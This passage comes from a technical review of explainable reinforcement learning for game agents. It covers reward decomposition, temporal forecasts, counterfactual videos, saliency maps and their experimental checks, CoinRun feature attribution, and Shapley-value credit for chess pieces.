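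Yau and colleagues used belief maps to diagnose a blackjack agent that had learned from a small, fixed set of recorded play. The agent stopped drawing cards too early, and its map overstated the chance of going bust on another card. Simulating the game forward would have shown how often the agent actually goes bust, but not that it had learned to overestimate that risk.

H is guaranteed to match Q only when the algorithm stores both as tables that start at zero. With neural networks, the match is approximate. The maps also grow with the square of the number of state-action pairs. The taxi game in the same experiments has 500 states and six actions, or 3,000 pairs, so a full table needs 3,000 × 3,000 = 9 million entries. For larger games, Yau and colleagues suggest recording expected concepts, such as a pinned knight in chess, instead of states.

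### Splitting the value by source

A more compact way to keep some of the lost information is to record where the reward comes from. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, train a separate Q-function for each type of reward, so that the total is their sum:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

Here *c* stands for a type of reward. To compare two actions, a researcher subtracts one action's components from the other's. Suppose a Pac-Man agent prefers left to right, and going left gains 12 more points from ghosts, 3 more from ordinary pills and 1 more from power pills, but loses 10 through a higher risk of dying. The net advantage is 6. Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten the explanation to the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. In this example, the 12 points from ghosts are enough to outweigh the 10 lost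 to the extra danger, so the explanation leaves out the pills.

The components are meaningful only if they all describe the same future. An earlier algorithm, Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), trained each component as if the agent cared only about that component's reward. In a small grid world, an HRA agent stood directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall. Its gold component was calculated as if the agent would later collect gold, and its treasure component as if it would later take the treasure. Taking the treasure ended the game and ruled out the gold, so every other action had a higher total value. Juozapaitis and colleagues avoid this by finding the action with the highest total and updating every component for that action. They prove that when the values are stored in a table, the components converge to the correct values for the best policy.

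They also trained an agent for Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game. The game's designers had added small "shaping" rewards for things like approaching the pad and slowing down, to make learning easier. Near the ground, where avoiding a crash should matter most, the differences in estimated value between actions came almost entirely from these shaping rewards. Juozapaitis and colleagues conclude that the shaping rewards govern the policy. They may be right, but the crash component of the estimate would also barely differ between actions if the agent could easily correct one badly timed engine burst.

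Splitting a value estimate into components can expose errors that the total hides. In the HRA version of Lunar Lander, some components predicted large positive values for penalties that can never be positive. The researchers traced the problem to the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) showed people bar charts of the components for an agent playing a strategy game, and the charts revealed that the agent's estimates included unwarranted penalties for attacking its own side.

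The method needs a game with several kinds of reward. Chess and Generals.io would have a single component, because only the result counts. *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) splits action values into expected amounts of three things, including shot value and time with the ball near the opponent's goal, and multiplies each amount by a weight. A researcher can change the weights to see how sensitive the total is to them, but this doesn't predict what players with other priorities would do. Those players would play differently and produce different amounts, so the new total isn't the value of their policy.

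### Splitting the value by time

Rewards also differ in when they arrive. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes a drone that can fly up to a chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the route up has a value of 3.26 and the route down 3.52. The paper proposes a network with one output for each of the next several steps and one for everything later. For the route down, it would output 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.81, and for the route up, four zeros followed by 3.26. Both routes give 4 points in total, so the drone prefers to go down only because it starts collecting rewards sooner.

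Existing agents for Breakout, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man were retrained to produce these forecasts, with little loss of score. The retrained network learns partly by imitating the old one, but it is a new agent, so its forecasts may not match those behind the original agent's moves.

Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, forecast events as well as rewards, an approach that would also work in games that reward only winning. They trained a taxi agent to pick up a passenger and drive to a destination without running out of fuel, in traffic that sometimes delayed it. Then they trained separate predictors for the probability of each event at each future step.

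Two states that differed by a single unit of fuel gave very different forecasts:

| Starting fuel | Refuelling | Pick-up | Drop-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Unlikely unless traffic causes delays | Steps 4–5 | Steps 9–11 |
| 9 | Steps 4–12 | Steps 18–23 | Steps 23–29 |

In this counterfactual comparison, the forecast shows that with less fuel, the agent now plans to go to the petrol station first. A drop in the value alone would show only that having less fuel is worse.

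Ruggeri and colleagues checked their forecasts against exact calculations and call them reliable. Mean squared errors were below 0.001, but for actions the agent had rejected, the largest error in the probability of a drop-off averaged 0.44 over ten training runs. The forecasts also treat each event separately. If refuelling and an early drop-off each have a probability of 50%, the forecast does not show whether they happen in the same games or in different ones.

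*TalkToAgent* (2025) splits action values by both source and time. A language model rewrites the reward function's code to return each part of the reward separately, so the researcher does not have to do this by hand.

### Showing the action the agent rejected

All these breakdowns are still numbers that a network predicts. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) presents COViz, a method that shows people the outcomes of actions instead. At each state, COViz forces the agent to take its second-best action, then lets it follow its policy for seven more steps. A video shows this alternative next to what the agent actually did.

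To choose which states to show, COViz compares the critic's value at the end of each path:

$$I(s)=\left|V(s_{\text{chosen}})-V(s_{\text{rejected}})\right|$$

Amitai and colleagues first tried selecting states by the gaps between their Q-values, but in those states the agent had such a strong incentive to undo the forced action that the two paths soon looked almost identical. COViz can have the same problem wherever an agent can easily reverse a single action, and Amitai and colleagues suggest forcing a sequence of actions in future versions.

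They tested COViz with three agents driving on a simulated highway. Each earned different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. Participants saw four scenes per agent and then judged which of two rewards the agent cared about more. In the first study, 115 people each saw one type of explanation. In the second, 49 people saw all three types, each with a different agent. The table gives the share of correct answers:

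| Explanation | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Clips of the agent only | 0.31 | – |
| COViz | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Reward decomposition | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| COViz and reward decomposition together | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The combination was significantly better than either method alone in both studies, while COViz and reward decomposition did not differ significantly from each other. Participants in the second study always saw the combination last, when they had had more practice, but the first study does not have this problem. If participants had only two possible answers, as in the sample question, guessing would give 0.50 and only the combination beat chance, although Amitai and colleagues describe the separate methods as better than guessing.

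The bars show which rewards favour an action, and the video shows what the agent does to earn them. One participant wrote that the combination helped and that either one alone was more confusing. But 28 of the 49 participants ranked COViz first, and 26 ranked the combination last.

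## Can highlighted regions of the screen be trusted as explanations?

A value estimate is one number for the whole screen. To find out which parts of the screen it depends on, researchers often draw a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an input that most affect the network's output when they change, usually as a coloured overlay on the game. If the map highlights a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man, it shows that changing those pixels in a particular way would change the output. A viewer might also conclude that the agent has noticed the ghost, and perhaps that it is running away, but the map alone doesn't support that.

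### How researchers make a saliency map

The method that needs the least computation uses gradients. In one backward pass through the network, it computes how fast the value estimate or an action's score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. However, tiny independent changes to pixels rarely correspond to anything that happens in a game, and *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* describes the resulting maps as generally poor.

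A gradient can also be zero for something that matters. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, rebuilt the Atari console as a program that a computer can differentiate, so they knew exactly what affects what. In Space Invaders, the joystick moves the player's cannon, but the plain gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick was zero everywhere because the cannon's position is a whole number, which an infinitesimal change in the input doesn't alter. Once they smoothed over neighbouring positions, the entire gradient for "right" fell on the cannon. They have not yet applied this to a trained agent. But a network's output can also stay constant under small changes to its input, so a dark area in a gradient map is weak evidence that nothing there matters.

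*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* proposed blurring instead. For a chosen point on the frame *I*, the method mixes in a blurred copy *A*:

$$I'=I\odot(1-M)+A\odot M$$

The mask *M* is strongest at the chosen point and fades to 0 around it, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The saliency of the point is half the squared change in the output, with one version for the critic and one for the policy:

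$$S_V=\tfrac12\bigl(V(I)-V(I')\bigr)^2,\qquad S_\pi=\tfrac12\bigl\lVert u(I)-u(I')\bigr\rVert^2$$

Here *u* is the list of action scores that the network converts into probabilities. The researchers repeated this at every fifth pixel in each direction, which gives 256 blurred copies of each 80×80 frame. They blurred the spot instead of covering it with a grey square because a square adds new edges and a new colour. Blurring the ball in Pong only makes its position less certain.

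Squaring the change in value removes its sign. If blurring a ghost raises the value by 0.2 and blurring a pill lowers it by 0.2, both get a saliency of 0.02, and the map doesn't show which one was the threat. The map also can't highlight the absence of something, because blurring an empty stretch of background doesn't change it.

The agents in that study were also recurrent, so they could carry information over from earlier frames, but the method blurs only the current one. This weakens the case that the Pong agent was just running through a fixed series of actions. Its map showed little besides its own paddle, but the network might have been using the ball's position in earlier frames.

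A third method, object saliency, works on whole objects. A program finds each object by matching it against a stored picture, paints over it in the background colour and records how much the action value changes. This gives one number per object and keeps its sign, which shows whether the object raised or lowered the value, but somebody has to supply the pictures.

### Making the map about one move

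Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) point out in *Explain Your Move* that these maps mix the reasons for a move with anything else that affects the position. In their main example, the chess engine Stockfish moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen, which works because a knight protects the bishop. White's own queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it makes every move worse, so the older methods highlight it. Removing one black pawn makes a different bishop move attractive, so they can highlight that pawn too.

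Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), removes a piece and asks two things about the chosen move *â*. The first is whether the move has become worse compared with the alternatives. SARFA converts the action values into shares that add up to 1 and measures how much of its share the chosen move loses between the original state *s* and the altered state *s*′:

$$P(s,\hat a)=\frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}},\qquad \Delta p=P(s,\hat a)-P(s',\hat a)$$

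The second is whether the removal has also reshuffled the other moves. SARFA computes shares among those moves alone and compares them before and after with the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*, which is 0 if nothing has changed. It then combines the two answers so that a low result on either one pulls the saliency down:

$$K=\frac{1}{1+D},\qquad S=\frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

With invented values for a position that has only three legal moves, the first of them the chosen one, the calculation comes out like this:

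| Piece removed | Values of the three moves | Saliency from the change in the best value | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1, 1 | – | – |
| White queen | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| White knight | 0, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.59 |
| Black pawn | 2, 3, 1 | 0.5 | 0.46 |

Each removal changes the value of the best available move by 1, so a map of changes in value can't distinguish between them. SARFA doesn't highlight the queen at all. It lowers the pawn's score only slightly here, partly because there are only two other moves, which limits how much their relative values can change.

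Puri and colleagues gave fifteen chess puzzles to forty players rated 1600 to 2000. The players solved 57% with no map and 72% with a SARFA map. They solved 41% with maps made by the formulas from *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* and 25% with maps of the change in the move's action value, so a poor map seems to be worse than none. The study shows that SARFA gives good hints, but it doesn't show that SARFA describes how the engine reached its move, because a map that a chess teacher drew by hand might help players just as much.

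SARFA shares some of the older methods' limits. It only removes pieces, so it can't mark an empty square or an open file as important. It also removes them one at a time. If two pieces guard a square and either would be enough, removing one leaves the square guarded, so both may get a saliency near zero. Shapley values address this problem by averaging over combinations of pieces.

### Does the map depend on what the agent learned?

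A saliency map can look sensible without reflecting what the agent learned. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and redrawing the map each time. A map that reflects what the agent learned should soon look completely different. They compared five methods on 1,000 states from each of four games, using agents trained with DQN, an algorithm that learns the value of each action and picks the action with the highest value.

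Maps from the original blurring method depended less on the output layer than maps from a similar method that covers patches of the screen. The output layer turns the network's internal features into action values. A map that barely changes when that layer's weights are random may therefore show where the network detects features, but it does little to explain how those features favour one action over another.

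Huber and colleagues also hid the whole screen and uncovered it a few pixels at a time, starting with the most salient, to see how quickly the agent's original output returned. The methods performed quite differently depending on whether that output was the value of the state or the advantage of the chosen action. A saliency map can therefore be good at showing what makes a state valuable but poor at showing what makes one move better than another.

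Comparing the regions an agent's map highlights with where people look is a weaker check. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes research in which agents' maps came closer to where people look during training. This change may be a sign of learning, but an agent can play well without using the same parts of the screen as a person would.

The best evidence for the blurring method comes from a test where the researchers already knew the answer. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of the screen that encoded the move a strong agent would make, then trained networks to imitate that agent. Control networks got random hint pixels. The two kinds of network were indistinguishable from their play, but the maps clearly showed the first kind relying on the hints.

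They then showed videos of one network of each kind to 31 students. Without saliency maps, 48% thought the network using the hints had the more robust strategy, and 36% chose the control. With the maps, 26% chose the network using the hints, and 58% chose the control. So a saliency map can expose a shortcut, at least when the shortcut is a fixed strip of pixels unrelated to the game, which is rare in ordinary games.

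### Inside a CoinRun network

Researchers who studied CoinRun in 2020 traced the value estimate to features inside the network rather than to pixels, then edited the network to check their findings. They trained a PPO agent for about two billion steps. The agent had no memory and saw only a single 64×64 image, with its speed shown in a corner. Because the coin is the only reward and the discount factor was 0.999, the value estimate is close to the probability of finishing the level.

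Their method, integrated gradients, starts from the activations *a* of a hidden layer, meaning the numbers that the layer passes on. *F* is the rest of the network, which turns those numbers into a value:

$$\text{attribution}=a\odot\int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha a)\,d\alpha$$

The integral averages the gradient along a straight path from all-zero activations to the real ones, which captures effects that a plain gradient map misses. For example, an activation might add 0.5 to the value as it rises from 0 to 1 and nothing beyond that. At 2, its gradient is 0, so a plain gradient map would not highlight it, but integrated gradients attribute the full 0.5 to it. The attributions add up to the difference between the actual estimate and the estimate for zero activations, and their signs show whether each activation raises or lowers the estimate.

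The layer produced 32 numbers for each location, too many to read. The researchers collected attributions from a few thousand game images and used non-negative matrix factorisation, which finds a small set of recurring patterns that together approximately reproduce the data. They found the image patches that activated each pattern most strongly and labelled the pattern by hand. One pattern responded to coins, one to buzzsaws, one to enemies moving left, and one to the agent or enemies moving right.

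The researchers overlaid these detectors on the game and reviewed some of the roughly 1 in 200 levels that the agent failed. In one, an enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw and hid it while the agent was in mid-air. The agent had no memory, so it drifted right as though the saw were gone, and the saw reappeared too late for the agent to avoid it. In another, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump and stepped off a box onto an enemy. The researchers chose these examples because they were clear, so they don't show how many failures could be explained this way.

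They also looked for moments when an outcome differed sharply from the critic's prediction. In one case, the estimate rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background happened to be next to a wall and activated the coin detector. In another, it fell from 94% to 85% when the crouching agent, grey-blue against a mottled background, activated the buzzsaw detector. Both errors were too brief to affect the agent's play. A plot of the value estimate alone would have shown these changes but not their causes.

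All of this still depended on people's labels for the patterns. To check the labels, the researchers changed the weights of the next layer so that it ignored one pattern, and ran each edited network on 10,000 levels. If the "buzzsaw" pattern really carries information about buzzsaws, the edited agent should run into buzzsaws and otherwise play as before:

| Network | Failures due to buzzsaws | Due to enemies moving left | Due to enemies moving right |
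|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Buzzsaw pattern removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Left-moving enemy pattern removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

The edits caused specific damage, and the rise in the last column is only a slight exception because enemies can turn around. The result also connects the critic to the policy. The researchers found the patterns through the value estimate, but the edits changed how the agent moved, which is possible because the value estimate and the policy share these layers.

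The edited network could still detect buzzsaws to some extent. When the researchers made the saws invisible, the original network hit them in 32.20% of levels, far more often than the edited network did when they were visible. The network must therefore have another way of detecting saws that the labelled pattern misses. An attribution map can correctly highlight some of what a network uses and still leave out the rest.

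The sign that a map gives a region can also mislead. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of a level. If reaching the end should add 2 percentage points to the estimate, the network could add 1 for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The estimates would be the same, but the second network's map would mark the wall as lowering the estimate. Moving the coin is a useful experiment because ordinary play can't distinguish these two networks as long as coins and walls always appear together.

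The method also worked much worse on agents trained with little variety. Two researchers rated what share of the patterns in each network made sense. The ratings averaged 20% for networks trained on 100 fixed levels and 84% for those trained on 100,000. The first group seemed to have memorised how long each level takes, and their attributions were scattered over background objects. The ratings were subjective, and the raters could partly guess which network they were looking at. If the result holds elsewhere, though, such maps are unlikely to work well for Atari agents, because Atari games start in much the same way every time.

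### From a bright patch to a claim that can fail

Most published interpretations of saliency maps have had no such check. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed 90 papers and found, in 11 of them, 46 claims about agents' behaviour that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of what the agent was doing, and only three had any further experimental support.

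Those three cases show that a suspicion about an agent can be tested with little effort. One group suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they placed an extra pellet beside the usual path, and the agent went past without eating it. They also turned a formation of aliens in Space Invaders upside down, and the agent kept shooting from its usual side. Another group suspected that an agent playing the submarine game Seaquest had not learned to surface for air, so they let it play several more games, and it mostly died of suffocation.

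By contrast, one of the untested claims was that a Seaquest agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues object that no observation could clearly show this to be false. They recommend stating every claim in the same form:

> {These concepts} are salient, so the agent has learned {this representation}, resulting in {this behaviour}.

In Breakout, a popular reading is that the bricks are salient because the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel through the wall, and so moves the paddle to hit the ball towards it. Stated this way, each part of the reading has consequences that can be tested. For instance, if the agent responds to tunnels in general, it should also respond to one in a different place.

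To test a claim like this, a researcher has to change the right thing. Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of intervention by what they alter:

| Intervention | Pixels | Game state | Concept in the claim | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Changed | Same | Same | Adding noise to the image |
| Semantics-preserving | Changed | Changed | Same | Mirroring the Breakout wall |
| Fat-hand | Changed | Changed | Changed | Teleporting the agent |

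Most saliency methods distort the picture. No state of the game would produce a blurred ball, for example, so the network's response to one may mean little. A fat-hand intervention changes something the researcher wants to hold constant, like a hand too big to move one piece without knocking over others. Whether an intervention counts as fat-hand depends on the claim being tested. Moving the player is a poor way to test a claim about how the agent responds to its position relative to enemies, but it may be harmless when testing a claim about the score display.

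Atrey and colleagues wanted semantics-preserving changes, so they used ToyBox, a set of reimplemented Atari games. A researcher can set the position of every object in these games, and the game then draws the screen. They trained agents with A2C, an actor-critic method, and tested three claims with gradient, blur and object saliency maps.

### The tunnel, the score and the enemies

In the first test, researchers shifted the Breakout wall sideways, which moved the tunnel but left it intact. If the saliency on the tunnel meant "this is a tunnel", it should have moved with the tunnel. Instead, it weakened when the wall moved left and strengthened when the wall moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the pattern, nor did mirroring the scene. The saliency depended heavily on the tunnel's position.

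This refutes the claim that the agent recognises tunnels wherever they appear, but it doesn't show that the agent never aims at one. An agent that always digs on the same side might have learned to send the ball to that part of the screen, which would look like tunnelling in every normal game. The experiment measured only the map, so to find out what the agent does about a tunnel on the other side, someone would have to let the game continue and track the ball.

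The second test used Amidar, a maze game like Pac-Man, in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player. Atrey and colleagues suggested that the agent might be using the score to guide its route, since the game is deterministic and a given score tends to come up at the same place. They changed the score in four ways: resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, and starting it at 3,000 and counting down.

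All four changed the rewards the agent collected, usually because it died earlier. But the saliency of the score followed almost the same course as in an undisturbed game. For object saliency, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274:

| Change to the displayed score | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Reset to 0 at intervals | 0.274 |
| Replaced by random numbers | 0.142 |
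| Counting down from 3,000 | 0.119 |
| Frozen | 0.041 |

Even the highest of these four correlations accounts for less than 8% of the variation. The paper's main text reports only one as statistically significant, while its appendix lists three, but all four are weak either way. Some of the correlation may come from the method. When an agent died early, the researchers set its saliency to 0 and froze its reward for the remaining steps, which shifts both measures at once.

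The agent did respond to the score that the map highlighted, since changing the display changed how well the agent did. But the map didn't show how the score affected the agent. The highlighting looked much the same whether the agent was playing normally or heading for an early death.

In the third test, Atrey and colleagues examined their impression that enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach the player, which would fit an agent that watches for nearby enemies to avoid them. Over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, object saliency showed no consistent relationship with distance. When they then moved the enemies closer or farther away, the correlations for the five enemies were between −0.06 and 0.04.

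In ordinary play, the blur maps showed nearer enemies as somewhat more salient, with correlations between distance and salience from −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13, with no consistent direction. The original pattern probably came from something else that tends to occur when enemies are close, perhaps the agent being in a particular part of the maze. Watching more frames of ordinary play would only have strengthened the false impression that closeness itself made enemies salient.

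Each test used a single trained agent, and none checked whether the agent dodges enemies. The tests show that these maps were poor evidence for the claims about behaviour, but the claims could still be true.

### Maps as a source of hypotheses

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring but not for explaining. One can accept this and still defend the maps, because they can help researchers choose which of the countless possible changes to the game are worth making. For example, the Ms. Pac-Man agents in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* played badly, and their maps highlighted the corridors but not the ghosts. This gave the researchers a reason to check the rewards, which they could have done without a map, and they noticed that the agent was not penalized for being caught by a ghost.

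Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) made this use of maps more rigorous in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They added up the saliency on each type of object over a fixed set of 50 images instead of interpreting single frames, repeated this throughout training and compared many agents. Their main method was layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output's score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs. They repeated the main comparisons with gradient and perturbation maps.

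In Breakout, agents trained with DQN and its variant QR-DQN, which both learn action values, ended up with about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20% for agents trained with A2C and PPO. If saliency shows what the agents rely on, changing the bricks' colour should hurt the DQN and QR-DQN agents more. After the change, those agents lost nearly all their score, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Recolouring a similar number of pixels in the score display and the upper wall affected none of the agents.

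Most of the 46 claims lacked a test like this one, which had ten agents per algorithm and a control. But it compares two families of algorithms, which differ in more than how much saliency falls on the bricks. Beylier and colleagues attribute part of the difference to replay, which means storing old experience and training on it again. Something about value-based training might produce both the saliency and the fragility, without one causing the other. Comparing DQN agents that differ in how much saliency falls on the bricks would distinguish these possibilities better.

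They also built a version of Pong with two balls and trained agents under different rewards. In 100 trials where an agent could reach only one of the balls, agents mostly went for the one with more saliency, even after the balls swapped colours. Agents predictably preferred the ball that earned a reward, but those that got no reward for the second ball still had some saliency on it and sometimes went to hit it. A researcher who knew only the reward function would probably not have predicted this.

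Someone has to define the objects before the method can be used, and Beylier and colleagues note that relations such as distance and speed are harder to label. The Amidar claim about nearby enemies depended on such relations.

Readers of a map also have to draw the right conclusion from it. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards: for eating dots, for eating energy pills and ghosts, for staying alive, and for losing a life as fast as possible. They showed 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked which of the four goals the agent was pursuing:

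| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from the agent's training | 53.0% |
| Forecast of the rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% |

With SARFA maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. People were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers, but only 24% of those were correct, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Their confidence therefore didn't indicate whether they were right.

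Some participants found the survey confusing, and SARFA was designed to explain a single move, not a goal. The maps may have correctly highlighted the pixels that mattered for that move. But a nearby ghost matters whether the agent's goal is to eat it, escape it or be caught by it, and the highlighting on the ghost looks the same in all three cases.

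## How much does each piece or object contribute to the estimate?

A saliency map can show that a ghost in Pac-Man matters to a value estimate, but usually not how much the ghost raises or lowers it. In a game with separate pieces, a researcher can measure a piece's contribution by removing it, evaluating the position again, and comparing the two estimates. Removing a whole piece also avoids the half-visible objects that blurring or masking can leave.

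### Removing one piece

Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026), in *PAWN*, define the value of a piece *x* in a chess position *P* as the evaluation with the piece minus the evaluation without it:

$$v_x=E(P)-E(P\setminus x)$$

*E* is a chess engine's evaluation in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Positive numbers favour White, so a useful black piece has a negative value. Kings have no removal value because an engine can't evaluate a board without them. A piece also has no removal value if removing it makes the position illegal, such as when it shields a king from check on the attacker's turn.

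Tang and colleagues used the engine Stockfish 17 to compute about 12 million removal values from each of two collections of grandmaster games. Because every removal needs another engine search, they then trained networks to predict the values directly. The simplest networks received only the piece's type, colour and square. A larger one also received a 512-number summary of the whole board, which came from a network trained to compress and reconstruct positions.

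On games with long time limits, the summary reduced the average error from 78 to 65 centipawns. The simple networks have to give every black bishop on g7 the same value, about 539 centipawns in Black's favour. The larger network gave 453 to a bishop blocked by pawns and 950 to one supporting an attack.

Tang and colleagues describe the remaining error as about 0.65 pawns, counting a pawn as 100 centipawns. In their data, however, removing a typical pawn changed the evaluation by about 150 centipawns, so the error is less than half the value of a typical pawn. Some of the error may arise because the board summary leaves out whose turn it is.

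The typical removal values, with a pawn as 1, look odd for the strongest pieces. The comparison is with values that DeepMind researchers derived in 2020 from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself:

| Piece | Removal value | AlphaZero-based value |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3.29 | 3.05 |
| Bishop | 3.54 | 3.33 |
| Rook | 3.77 | 5.63 |
| Queen | 5.14 | 9.5 |

Tang and colleagues suspect this happens because Stockfish ties its evaluations to the chance of winning. Losing a knight is often enough to lose the game, so losing a queen can't make the result much worse. If so, the effect of losing a piece depends on what else the player has already lost, and removing only one piece can't measure that.

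### Why removals need not add up

Suppose a player has a rook and a knight, which together are worth 6 points. The rook alone is worth 4, the knight alone is worth 1, and having neither is worth 0. Removing the rook lowers the value from 6 to 1, so its removal value is 5. Removing the knight lowers it from 6 to 4, so its removal value is 2. The two removal values add up to 7, although the pieces together are worth only 6.

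The extra point comes from the pieces' interaction, which is the difference between their joint effect and the sum of their separate effects. Separately they are worth 4 + 1 = 5, and having both adds 1 more. Removing either piece eliminates the interaction, so the removal values count it twice.

Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divide the total without double counting. Imagine placing the pieces on the board one at a time, in every possible order, and recording how much each one adds when it arrives:

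| Order | Rook adds | Knight adds |
|---|---|---|
| Rook, then knight | 4 | 2 |
| Knight, then rook | 5 | 1 |
| Average | 4.5 | 1.5 |

The averages are the Shapley values, and they add up to 6. With *n* pieces, the general formula for piece *i* is:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

*N* is the full set of pieces, *S* is a set of pieces already on the board, |*S*| is the number of pieces in *S*, and *v* gives the value of any set. The bracketed term is the value that piece *i* adds to *S*. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the pieces in *S* come before *i*. For the rook, *S* is either empty or contains only the knight, and each case has a weight of ½. The rook's contribution is therefore ½ × (4 − 0) + ½ × (6 − 1) = 4.5.

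Removal can also give too little credit. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) describes a parliament in which three parties hold 49, 49 and 2 of the 100 seats. Any two of them have a majority. If all three support a law, it still passes when one withdraws, so each party's removal value is 0, although its Shapley value is ⅓. The same problem arises when two chess pieces guard the same square, because removing one leaves the other guarding it.

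Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that meets four conditions: the credits add up to the total, two players who always add the same amount get equal credit, a player who never adds anything gets none, and the credits for a weighted sum of two games are the same weighted sum of the credits for each game.

However, the Shapley values no longer show the interaction between the pieces. They would not change if the rook alone were worth 4.5 and the knight alone 1.5, even though the pieces would then gain nothing from being together. To find the interaction, a researcher needs all four evaluations, as in Crafter tests that try every combination of two features.

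### Shapley values on a chessboard

*Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (Spinnato, 2025) applies this idea to whole positions using SHAP, a popular method for estimating Shapley values for machine-learning models. Each piece other than the kings is a player in Shapley's sense. The value of a set of pieces is White's estimated chance of winning with only those pieces and the two kings on the board. A board with just the kings is a draw, which counts as 0.5.

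Spinnato first converts the engine's centipawn score *s* into a probability:

$$p(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.00368\,s}}$$

Converting engine scores to win probabilities keeps forced checkmates, which engines represent with arbitrarily large scores, from outweighing everything else. It also creates interactions between pieces. Suppose White has two rooks, each worth exactly 500 centipawns with or without the other. White's chance of winning is 0.50 with neither rook, 0.86 with one and 0.98 with both. Removing one rook lowers that chance by only about 0.11, but removing both lowers it by 0.48. Each rook's Shapley value is 0.24. The rooks don't interact in centipawns, so whether two pieces seem to work together depends partly on the unit of measurement.

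A position with *n* pieces besides the kings has 2ⁿ subsets of those pieces, which is 16,384 for 14 pieces and over a billion for the 30 at the start of a game. Spinnato therefore samples up to 10,000 altered boards per position and puts the practical limit at around 14 pieces. A position that size takes about five minutes on a laptop.

Some of the altered boards are illegal, for instance because the side to move already has the enemy king in check. The program then gives the move to the other side and, if the board is still illegal, scores it as a draw (0.5). Both fixes can distort the credits, since having the move can decide a chess game and the program assigns the 0.5 without evaluating the board.

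The published examples mostly match what a chess teacher might say. A black rook blocked in by pawns contributes 0.32 to Black's chances, while White's freer rook contributes 0.56 to White's. A bishop that pins the enemy queen, so the queen can't safely leave the bishop's line, ranks as the second-best piece on the board. In a position that Black is winning, a white pawn on f4 counts as helping Black, because White can give checkmate on several of the altered boards without it.

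White would not necessarily be better off without that pawn in the actual game, because other pieces are missing from those boards too. In the Shapley formula, removing a piece from the full position has a weight of only 1/*n*, or one fourteenth when there are 14 pieces, and the rest of the average comes from boards with fewer pieces. Spinnato warns that a piece's credit is not the change that its removal would cause. Tang and colleagues cite this study as the origin of their removal definition, but the two measures can give the same piece quite different values.

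The method also can't assign credit to a king. In one of Spinnato's examples, the best move is a quiet king move, but the explanation can't include the king. Spinnato chose the examples to illustrate familiar themes and did not test the explanations on players, so it is unclear how often the credits would help someone understand a position.

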